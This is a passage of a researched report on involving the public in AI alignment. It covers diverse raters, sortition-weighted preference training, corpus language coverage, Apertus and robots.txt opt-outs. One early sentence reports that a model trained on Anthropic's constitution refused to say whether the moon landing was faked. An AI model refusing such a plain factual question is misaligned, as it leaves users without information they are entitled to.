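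Consulting Americans changed how the model behaved without bringing its opinions closer to theirs. Participants had asked for a balanced and impartial model, and a model that does what people want will not necessarily answer a survey as they would. The model with the public's constitution was also more willing to state facts on contested subjects. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

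The experiment did not directly test how closely either model followed its principles, and it involved one country and one older model. OpenAI has since run its own survey, called collective alignment, and a Swiss research project has written a Swiss AI Charter for its model.

A later study, *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that standard tests can miss much of what a constitution does. It used software to distil two sets of ten principles from human input. The first drew only on people's choices between pairs of answers. The second also drew on the reasons they gave, and on rules that people had written in a survey before they talked to any model. Such rules tend to cover dangers that rarely come up in ordinary conversations with a model that already behaves well. Of 51 participants in a survey, 41 preferred the second set for their own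 use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States.

Small models trained on the two sets of principles had nearly identical scores for knowledge and bias. The researchers gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and read the answers themselves. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the answers from the model trained on reasons and rules, against 37 per cent from the other. But people judged the individual principles in the two sets about equally good, so it is hard to say which principles made the difference.

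### When a different public does the rating

Most preference data come from whoever signs up to do the work, and datasets seldom record who those people were. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents one that does. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and include samples matched to the American and British populations by age, ethnicity and gender. Each participant filled in a survey about themselves and their values, then held up to six conversations with models, some on subjects of their choice and some on personal values or controversial issues. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset covers 8,011 conversations with 21 models. All the participants spoke English, and as a group they were whiter, more Western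 and better educated than the world's population.

The choice of raters affected which model ranked highest. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and one of the models from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among Africans. People also raised different subjects, and a model that did well on controversial subjects could do badly on ordinary requests.

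Training a model on a different group's ratings can change its answers, but the changes may be small. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 American and German participants rate answers to gender-related prompts. They then trained separate copies of seven small models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. Copies trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', as did copies trained on white participants' ratings compared with Black participants'. The differences were only about 3 to 5 percentage points.

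This may be because people with the same trait often disagreed. Within each group, raters' agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Knowing someone's gender or politics therefore helps only a little to predict how they will rate an answer, which limits what any quota can achieve.

### Choosing raters by lottery

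Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply sortition to PRISM's lopsided pool of raters as follows.

1. **Quotas.** They set targets for American adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The panel's share in each category had to fall within a tenth of the target, so a target of 50 per cent allowed anything from 45 to 55. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.
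2. **Lottery.** Many different panels satisfy the quotas. An algorithm assigns a probability to each, in a way that makes the smallest chance any rater has of being selected as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. People with the same traits get the same chance.
3. **Hard Panel.** The researchers draw one panel and train the model only on its members' preferences.
4. **Soft Panel.** They keep everybody's preferences but weight each rater by their chance of selection.

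In training, a model receives a penalty, called the loss, for each comparison between two answers. The loss is high when training has not yet made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Sana and colleagues first average the losses for each rater, so that somebody who made 100 comparisons counts no more than somebody who made ten. If Lᵢ is the average for rater i, pᵢ is that rater's chance of selection, and k is the size of the panel, then

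Soft Panel loss = (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ) / k

A pool might contain 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates in a country where 40 per cent of adults are graduates. A panel of ten that matches the country needs four graduates and six non-graduates, so each graduate has a 5 per cent chance of selection (4 in 80) and each non-graduate a 30 per cent chance (6 in 20). The Hard Panel uses only the ten people selected. The Soft Panel uses all 100 but gives each non-graduate six times the weight of a graduate, so non-graduates account for 60 per cent of the total weight in the loss. If the average loss is 0.5 for graduates and 0.8 for non-graduates, the overall loss is 0.56 unweighted and 0.68 with the Soft Panel. Improving the answers that non-graduates consider bad therefore reduces the loss more under the Soft Panel than it would without weighting.

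Sana and colleagues trained Meta's open Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and tested them against the constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 4 points for first place in a ranking and 0 for last.

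| Preferences used in training | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three sizes. The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM in 62 per cent of direct comparisons, but the Soft Panel model did so in only 52 per cent.

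The gap between these two figures is puzzling. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel loss equals the average loss over all the Hard Panels that the lottery could have drawn. If the improvement came from matching the population, weighting should have captured much of it, but it captured little. The single panel they drew may have been better than most by chance. Repetition may also explain the gap. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the Hard Panel model went through each comparison about 20 times and the model trained on all of PRISM only twice. The researchers partly tested this by shortening the training for the two smaller datasets until all the models had changed by a similar amount. The models ranked in the same order, though the gaps shrank a little. Drawing several more panels, and some random groups of 145 people without quotas, would help settle the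 question.

The panel also drew only 56 of its 145 members from PRISM's US study, and 27 from the British one. A British graduate of the right age and religion could fill an American quota, although her views on guns or healthcare might differ from those of Americans. PRISM's ordinary US sample, which was not chosen by lottery, came second, so a developer that wanted a model for Americans could get some of the benefit by asking Americans without holding a lottery.

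The standard for ranking answers was also American. A high ranking means that GPT-5.2 rated an answer as fitting principles that about 1,000 Americans had approved. Many of those principles, such as giving clear and honest answers, would be popular almost anywhere. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the choice of raters affects a small model, but weaker evidence that sortition is the best way to choose them.

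### Do people have views to reflect?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often don't hold the opinions that consultation assumes a survey or rating can record. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Psychologists have since shown that people often form a preference on the spot, and that the wording of the question can affect which option they prefer.

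Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in preference data by searching PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

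The researchers classified 44 cases in which identical text received very different scores. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. The sample is small, and the categories involve a good deal of judgement.

The results were more worrying for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100, and rated a reworded version of it 0. More consistent raters scored requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the requests.

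The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Somebody who gives almost every request a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may favour strict people over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer cannot solve inconsistency by excluding a particular kind of person.

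In PRISM, about four-fifths of the repeated ratings were within 15 points of each other. The objection also applies at least as much to current practice, since companies already train models on quick ratings by paid workers. It is mainly an argument for asking people differently. Polis at least lets people pass on a statement, whereas PRISM participants had to score even a reply to "Hello". Organisers can also repeat some questions to check whether people answer consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that even a few repeated items would reveal something about the quality of the data. Another option is to give participants time and evidence before they answer, as citizens' assemblies do.

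### Do majorities override minorities?

A public constitution could replace the views of a few employees with those of the majority. Group-aware consensus offers some protection, because a statement fails if either of the two groups mostly rejects it. But the software forms those groups from broad voting patterns, so a small minority may not get its own group. Suppose 14 per cent of each group belong to a religious minority, all of whom oppose a statement that everybody else supports. The statement scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and passes. At the cut-off Huang and colleagues used, a minority spread evenly over both groups would need to make up about 15 per cent of participants to block a statement.

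Majorities sometimes look after minorities. The principle on disability in the public's constitution had support in both groups, although most participants presumably had no disability. Such support is most likely when the majority gives up little by offering it, and a minority whose wishes conflict with everyone else's cannot count on it.

Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of people from PRISM's American sample, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how much other people would like that model. The whole population liked the models chosen by groups of 100 white participants slightly better than those chosen by representative groups of 100, so an all-white panel would seem the better choice to anyone who looked only at the average. But non-white people liked the white groups' choices less than the representative groups' choices.

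Sortition gives minorities seats roughly in proportion to their numbers, so a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would get one or two places out of 145. Sana and colleagues set their quotas for one trait at a time, so a panel can meet its quotas for women and for Black members and still include hardly any Black women. Training also averages the losses for a small group's few members with everyone else's.

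How developers combine ratings can matter more than who supplies them. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, while using only the majority's rating for each answer reduced it by 0.158. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, at 0.229, even though it also leaves one rating per answer. Majority voting therefore seems to do worse more because it discards dissent than because it leaves less data.

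*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes a related problem with merging raters' labels. Training then rewards a model for a decisive choice as much when raters were split as when they agreed, so it doesn't encourage more care on divisive questions. Developers could fix this by keeping the individual ratings, at little extra cost, since they have already paid for them.

People will still disagree, however well their views are counted. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

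## What happens when researchers and communities build the training corpus?

A developer can ask new groups to rate answers or write principles and still train its model on a corpus that nobody outside the company has seen. Some researchers and volunteers have instead built their own corpora and published what went into them. Knowing which people the usual corpora cover helps in judging whether these did better.

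### Whom the usual corpora cover

Frontier developers keep their corpora private, so the available figures come from open collections. Most of these start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that developers have used for models from GPT-3 to Falcon. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) estimates that English makes up 45.14 per cent of the archive and Chinese 5.19 per cent.

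The remaining languages get very uneven shares. FineWeb-2, an open collection of cleaned non-English web pages, holds almost 4.6 billion documents in 1,811 languages. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian has 13.3 per cent of the documents, Mandarin 12.7 per cent and German 9.4 per cent, while Hindi has 0.45 per cent and Bengali 0.31 per cent. The 1,770 or so languages outside the top 40 share 2.4 per cent.

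The corpus has twice as many documents in Danish as in Hindi, although about 6 million people speak Danish and about 350 million speak Hindi as their first language. That is roughly seven documents for each Danish speaker and one for every 17 first-language Hindi speakers. The corpus reflects what people publish on the web fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how many people speak each language.

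The number of languages in a corpus is also a poor guide to which countries it represents. *AtlasNLP* (2026) traced language datasets to the countries they represent and found that 89.2 per cent of the Chinese-language records concerned China. Other large languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, are spoken in many countries, so a corpus with plenty of either might still contain little from Bolivia or Yemen.

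A corpus can also cover a region mostly in English rather than in local languages. For the Caribbean, *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) counted 66.5 million English documents in the FineWeb collections and 3.6 million in the region's other main languages, about 5 per cent of the total. The share for local languages is no higher in Oceania or Middle Africa. A model trained on these collections could learn a good deal about Haiti without learning much Haitian Creole.

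Governments wrote some of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from the same collections. These articles are a small share of the total, but in a language with few independent news sites, they could supply much of what a model learns about current affairs.

### What the filters remove

Quality filters then change who is represented, because they favour pages that resemble their reference corpus. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the main studies. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of GPT-3's filter over articles from American school newspapers, and the filter gave higher scores to articles from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

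Cruder filters can do more damage. The developers of C4, an older corpus drawn from Common Crawl, deleted every page that contained any of about 400 banned words. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 6 per cent of those in white American English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is still often underrepresented in open corpora, and that some of the text that remains misrepresents how people speak it.

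Small languages can disappear from the corpus even earlier, when software sorts pages by language. The software makes errors most often in languages with little text to learn from, and it may discard a page in a minority dialect as bad English or French. Other filters keep text that a small language model predicts well, which favours text similar to that model's training data.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested quality filters on Common Crawl pages and found that most of the harmful sentences survived. If a filter removes a group's writing but leaves the abuse in place, developers have little basis for defending that loss on safety grounds.

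Some groups appear in too little text even to check for bias. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) looked for mentions of 17 world regions in 102,727 English documents to test how four filters treated them. Seven regions appeared in fewer than 50 usable sentences, so the main analysis left them out.

### ROOTS, a corpus built by volunteers

The largest early attempt by researchers to build their own training corpus was BigScience, a project in which more than 1,000 volunteers built a language model in 2021 and 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, which used a French public supercomputer to train the model. The model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters and was trained on a 1.6-terabyte corpus called ROOTS.

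The volunteers chose the sources largely by hand. The organisers began with widely spoken languages and some related languages in Africa and India. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could then add a language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues report in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2022) that 62 per cent of the text came from sources that participants had selected and documented. The rest came from a web crawl. Fluent speakers set the filters for their own languages, so they could correct a filter that wrongly rejected ordinary writing.

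ROOTS covered 46 human languages, with English making up about 30 per cent of the corpus. It had no German, Russian or Japanese, apparently because no group of volunteers took them on. Some of the languages it did include had almost no text. Swahili made up about 0.02 per cent of the corpus, and Tumbuka, which millions of people speak in Malawi and Zambia, had roughly as much text as a novella.

BLOOM did better in languages that had more text in the corpus. It could translate between well-covered languages but did poorly with Swahili and Yoruba, which its developers blamed on the shortage of text. Speakers of those two languages had gained a say in the corpus but did not get a useful model. Still, BigScience published how it made its choices, so other people could see what had gone wrong.

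### Communities that began with a task

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, started with machine translation. In 2020 Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues described how its members, some without formal training, had gathered translations and built test systems for more than 30 African languages. Speakers judged the output for about a third of these languages. Much of the early text came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, because few other publishers had translated so much into so many African languages. Systems trained on it learned a vocabulary skewed towards religious terms.

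Masakhane's members later commissioned translations of news. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), Adelani and colleagues tested 16 African languages and found that the best approach was to further train a large existing model on a small number of good translations. A community that can't build a full corpus could therefore still improve a model for its own language.

Aya applied a similar idea to chatbots. Cohere For AI, the research arm of a Canadian AI company, recruited about 3,000 people in 119 countries, who wrote or corrected some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. The Aya model, released in 2024, covered 101 languages and beat an instruction-following version of BLOOM on most tests. But the volunteers worked on post-training, after Google had already pretrained the underlying model, mT5, on a corpus they had not helped build.

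Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose data licence was cited earlier as an example of citizen control, had a still narrower task, transcribing spoken Māori. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to train speech recognition software that is about 92 per cent accurate. The broadcaster keeps the recordings and decides who may use them. Mushkani treats this kind of authority over licensing as a form of participation in its own right.

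Masakhane and Te Hiku both had clear results for the people they meant to help. Their members could check a translation or transcript against what they knew to be right, and the projects needed thousands of good examples rather than billions of pages. General-purpose models are harder to build this way because users may ask about anything.

### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

Apertus, a Swiss language model, is the most ambitious recent attempt. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the country's two federal institutes of technology, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and other partners. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

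Researchers at these institutions chose the sources. They mainly used open web collections, including FineWeb-2, and processed them as follows.

1. **Consent.** They looked up which websites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted everything from those sites, including pages collected as far back as 2013.
2. **Privacy.** They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, except in code and mathematics.
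3. **Toxicity.** They trained classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5 per cent of documents with the worst scores in each.
4. **Quality.** In the 20 non-English languages with the most text, they kept the best third or the best tenth of the documents. They sampled the others at random, since there was too little text to be choosy.
5. **Mixture.** They gave about 40 per cent of the corpus to languages other than English, and kept those languages in the proportions found on the web.

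Apertus's 40 per cent share of non-English data is high compared with the roughly 10 per cent in current models, according to estimates cited in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* But that 40 per cent resembles the web rather than Switzerland or the world. The team also collected Swiss court decisions, parliamentary records and texts in Romansh, the country's fourth national language, then left them out of pretraining to keep it neutral.

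Romansh speakers did benefit. About 60,000 people speak the language, which has several written varieties. The team tested translation between German and six of these varieties, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. The table compares Apertus with Meta's Llama 3.3 on three of them.

| Translation | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
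|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun to German | 41.3 | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| Sursilvan to German | 31.0 | 37.3 | 28.0 |
| Sutsilvan to German | 20.3 | 27.9 | 16.0 |
| German to Sursilvan | 12.8 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| German to Sutsilvan | 7.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Even the small Apertus model beat a Llama model about nine times its size. All three models were much better at reading Romansh than at writing it, and their writing scores were too low for official use.

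It is not clear how much of this improvement came from the corpus. In post-training, the team gave Apertus almost 47,000 Romansh examples, including dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the varieties apart. These are close to what the test measures. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not separate the effects of these examples and pretraining, but Masakhane's experience suggests that the examples produced much of the improvement.

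Apertus did worse than its American rival, Llama 3.3, on a test of Swiss regional knowledge that the Apertus team wrote in English and the four national languages. The larger Apertus model answered 67.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.3 answered 74.3 per cent. The gap was wider on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, where Apertus scored 58.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 scored 71.9 per cent. Apertus had the best average for cultural knowledge among models whose developers publish all their data and code, so openness and a smaller budget may have lowered its scores more than wide coverage raised them. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, adds that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems.

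### The Swiss AI Charter

The Swiss public had a small part in post-training. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. One article requires that humans keep control and forbids the AI from seeking power. The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article.

The team reports that agreement with the articles averaged 97.3 per cent, excluding people who were neutral or unsure. When those people are included, about 91 per cent said that chatbots should always or usually follow an article. Support was lowest for the article on professional advice, under which the model would educate people but not give licensed advice.

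The high approval is unsurprising, because the articles call for clear answers, verified facts and respect. Unlike voters in Swiss referendums, participants could not add a principle or choose between two that conflict. They did rank the articles, and put knowledge and sound reasoning well ahead of the rest. Collective decision-making ranked among the lowest, although the charter presents it as a Swiss tradition. The survey amounts to consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Participants in Anthropic's experiment had more influence because they wrote the statements themselves.

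To train Apertus to follow the Charter, the team collected answers to 72,698 prompts on controversial subjects from Apertus, the American model Llama and the Chinese model Qwen. A Qwen model then scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the Charter, and the team trained Apertus on the scores. The team therefore relied on a Chinese company's model to interpret Swiss values for a Swiss model. They checked its scoring on answers they had deliberately made worse, but that does not show whether Swiss people would have agreed with its scores on questions that divide them.

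The team has said that it will open the Charter to wider participation. It has made no similar promise about the data mixture.

### What happened next

In July 2026 the developers released Apertus 1.5, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) say incorporates feedback on the first version and can take in images and sound. The developers continued training the original models instead of starting again. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, they trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. Anyone whose preferences about the original corpus were overlooked would therefore have had to wait for a later version or hope that the added data compensated.

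Swissinfo reported mixed results from Apertus's first year. The models had been downloaded more than four million times, and the project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside uses. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. But the Zurich agency Liip, which tested it for a service that answers citizens' questions, had not used it for any client. One engineer who works with Apertus estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models at release.

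Because Apertus is open, people outside Switzerland have been able to continue the work. AI Singapore adapted the model for several South-East Asian languages, partly because it could see exactly what data had gone in. A community that dislikes the Swiss team's choices can also adapt the model if it has the computers and staff, but most speakers of the 1,811 languages do not have these resources.

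The researchers who built Apertus knew little about how ordinary people used it. In September 2026, Proton, a Swiss technology company, added Apertus 1.5 to its chatbot Lumo. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, writes that this gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. Commercial developers get such feedback from huge numbers of conversations. Researchers on a public project could therefore have a more representative corpus than commercial developers and still know less about what their users need.

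### Why wider coverage may not give better answers

Most languages have too little text. About 6 trillion tokens of Apertus's training data were in languages other than English. If documents were equally long in every language, the roughly 1,770 languages outside the top 40 would have shared about 145 billion of these tokens, an average of about 82 million each. That is the length of several hundred novels, while English had trillions of tokens. Most of these languages would have been well below the average.

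The text available in small languages may also be poor. Apertus's developers applied their quality and toxicity filters only to languages with plenty of text, so machine translations and advertisements in small languages could enter the corpus. Stricter filters would have left almost no text in those languages. BigScience dealt with this problem by asking fluent speakers to set the filters, but it needed speakers of only 46 languages.

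A model's languages also share a fixed number of parameters, so adding languages leaves less capacity for each. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues showed that training a model on 100 languages instead of 7, without making it larger, lowered its average accuracy on a reasoning test from 71.8 to 67.7 per cent. They called this the curse of multilinguality.

Adding text in other languages can also help a model learn a language with little text of its own. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 very small models on different mixtures of over 250 languages. For languages with little text, a moderate amount of text in other languages helped about as much as having up to a third more text of their own. The benefit was larger when the added languages had similar grammar. Models did worse on languages with plenty of text when other languages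 were mixed in, and too much added text hurt performance in every language. Extra Italian might therefore help with Romansh more than extra Japanese would, even though neither adds any Romansh to the corpus.

Post-training can undo choices made in the corpus. A developer might collect a lot of Yoruba text but then use examples translated from English to teach the model to answer questions, so that it writes Yoruba with American assumptions. For uncontroversial subjects, the Apertus team scored answers using a reward model (software that predicts which answers people will prefer) built on Llama. Its scores probably shaped the tone of Apertus's answers in every language, whatever the corpus contained. It is hard to measure how far a model that is fluent in a language also reflects its speakers' outlook, and none of the projects described here has measured this directly.

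Nobody appears to have trained two models of a useful size that differ only in who chose the corpus. BLOOM, Aya and Apertus differ from their rivals in budget, design and post-training as well as data, so their results cannot isolate the effect of participation. Chang and colleagues changed only the text, but their models were far too small to hold a conversation, and no community chose the mixtures. A more recent experiment did change the corpus according to other people's decisions, but those decisions were to withdraw from it.

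### When websites refuse

Website owners can withhold their pages by editing robots.txt, a small file that specifies which pages automated crawlers may collect. The file can block one company's crawler and allow another's. It works only if the crawler follows it, and a block normally stops future visits but doesn't remove pages already copied.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Apertus, tested how much performance a model loses when its training data excludes websites that block AI crawlers. They took a collection of educational web pages and made a second version without any site that was blocking these crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, keeping everything else the same.

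Across ten general tests, the model trained on all the pages averaged 42.5 per cent and the model trained without the sites that refused averaged 42.8. Removing 1,158 news sites as well gave 42.6. The researchers think removing the news sites made so little difference because other sites republish the news or repeat the same facts. Text matching *New York Times* articles, for instance, still appeared in the training data that excluded the newspaper's own site.

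These averages are less reassuring than they look. On a five-option test of common sense, both models scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. The restricted model's slight lead came from a two-option test, on which it scored 57.5 per cent and the other model 52.2. Without that test, the model trained on all the pages would have been slightly ahead. Small models may be too weak for tests to detect what they have lost, and none of the ten tests measured whose views or experiences were missing.

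More specific tests did show losses. The restricted model was worse at recalling facts stored in tables and lists, and at spotting false statements written to mislead it. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues added the missing medical pages late in training, and the model's medical knowledge improved. Medical publishers had in effect set a small capability limit, but it restricted useful knowledge, and nobody had weighed the benefits against the risks.

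Refusal also lowered the share of news and science and raised the share of personal blogs. The overall change was small, but few citizens would choose it for a model that gives medical advice.

### Who refuses, and who decides for them

Large sites restrict crawlers far more often than small ones. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, examined the websites behind three major corpora. Among the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, 26.5 per cent had restrictive rules in robots.txt, against 3.4 per cent of a random sample. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reviews newer counts, including one in which 60 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites.

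Blocking at those two rates can change a corpus considerably. Suppose a corpus draws on 100 reputable news sites and 100 misinformation sites, and its developers delete every site that blocks an AI crawler, as the Apertus team did. About 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites remain, so the reputable share falls from 50 to 31 per cent, even though nobody wanted a less reliable corpus and every owner was entitled to refuse. A developer could offset some of this by filtering for quality or paying for licences, but it would then be choosing the sources again.

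In October 2026, Lawenda used software to visit 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent of German sites to 3.82 per cent of Czech sites. Popular sites were 3.6 to 13 times as likely as others to have opted out.

Many owners may not have known that they had opted out. In the Czech Republic, 78 per cent of the opt-outs came from default settings, almost all at Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Shoptet added the setting in August or September 2026, and about 60 per cent of its Czech shops had it in October. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent. Where owners had to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1 per cent did.

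Lawenda calls this delegated consent. It weakens the claim that a corpus built from the remaining sites respects its writers' wishes. Shop owners on a platform without such a default have not agreed to anything either, and on a forum or newspaper website, the person who controls robots.txt is often not the person who wrote the text. *Common Corpus* (2025) instead collects text under licences that permit reuse. This provides stronger evidence of consent but leaves out everyone who never thought about licensing.

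Opt-outs also distort measurements of how many sites opt out. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler tend to be missing from the archive that researchers use to study the web. Lawenda found that 4.30 per cent of a random sample from the official register of Slovak websites had opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent of the sites listed in Common Crawl, which understated the rate by about a third.

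Opt-outs have so far removed about 8 per cent of the English text available to Apertus and 4 per cent of the text in other languages, with most of the non-English loss in large European languages. This shifted the training data slightly towards smaller languages, whose websites seldom opt out. Data restrictions matter more in post-training, where the Apertus team found that keeping only suitably licensed examples lowered the average multilingual test score by about 4 per cent.

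In a small language, however, one refusal can take away much of the text. When Masakhane asked for permission to keep using JW300, the Jehovah's Witnesses refused, and many African languages had nothing of similar size to replace it. The publisher was within its rights, but the speakers of those languages had no part in the decision. Te Hiku Media also withholds its recordings from outside developers, which leaves less spoken Māori for general models, but it answers to the people whose voices it recorded, and they have their own speech software.

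## How could one corpus be divided among groups that want different things?

Te Hiku Media did not need anyone else's agreement about its recordings. The developer of a general-purpose model has one corpus for everybody, so a larger share for one source leaves less for the others. Inviting more people into the decision does not resolve this conflict, because someone still has to combine their requests. A lottery like the one Sana and colleagues used for raters can select the participants, but the same panel with the same preferences could produce very different corpora under different rules for counting those preferences.

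Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn conflicting preferences into one decision. Theorists list the properties a good rule should have, then prove which rules have them and which properties are incompatible. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use the theory when they combine human feedback in post-training. Bachmann and colleagues extend this approach to the rest of development by matching each choice with a voting problem that theorists have already studied.

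| Decision | Voting problem |
|---|---|
| Which tests a model must pass | Electing a committee |
| What score it needs on a test | Choosing one number |
| The data mixture | Dividing a budget |
| Which kinds of data to exclude | Approving or rejecting each kind |
| How to label an example | Voting to find a correct answer |
| Which architecture to use | Electing a single winner, perhaps with vetoes |
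| Which written principles to adopt | Electing a committee |

Developers already use voting rules, though often not deliberately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ordinary training on preference data behaves much like the Borda count, a voting method that here scores each answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which critics say rewards blandness. Corpora also have implicit voting rules. For example, the Apertus team kept its non-English languages in the proportions found on the web, which in effect gave each web page one vote.

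A capability threshold is an easier case than a data mixture if it is a single number. Suppose five panel members would accept a yearly risk of disaster of at most 1, 2, 3, 5 and 50 in a million. The average is about 12 and the median is 3. If the last member claims to accept 1,000, the average rises to about 202 but the median stays at 3. Bachmann and colleagues suggest medians for thresholds for this reason. A data mixture consists of several numbers that must add up to 100 per cent, which makes it much harder to be fair and discourage lying at the same time.

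### Three ways to divide the same corpus

Suppose a country's developers can train on general web pages (source A), books and journals (source B), and writing in a minority language (source C). People may have views on what share of the corpus each source should supply, though they are unlikely to have views on individual documents. Suppose 60 per cent of the population want A, B and C in percentage shares of 90/10/0, 30 per cent want 40/60/0, and 10 per cent want 20/0/80.

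The distance between a result and a group's wish is the sum of the gaps for the three sources. If the result is 68/24/8, the smallest group's distance is 48 + 24 + 72 = 144, out of a maximum of 200.

| Rule | Result (A/B/C) | Distance for the 60% group | For the 30% group | For the 10% group | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 68/24/8 | 44 | 72 | 144 | 62 |
| Weighted median | 90/10/0 | 0 | 100 | 160 | 46 |
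| Smallest worst case | 47/17/37 (rounded) | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

The average is fair in the sense that it gives everyone's request the same weight. The smallest group is a tenth of the population, so source C gets a tenth of the 80 per cent that group asked for, or 8 per cent of the corpus.

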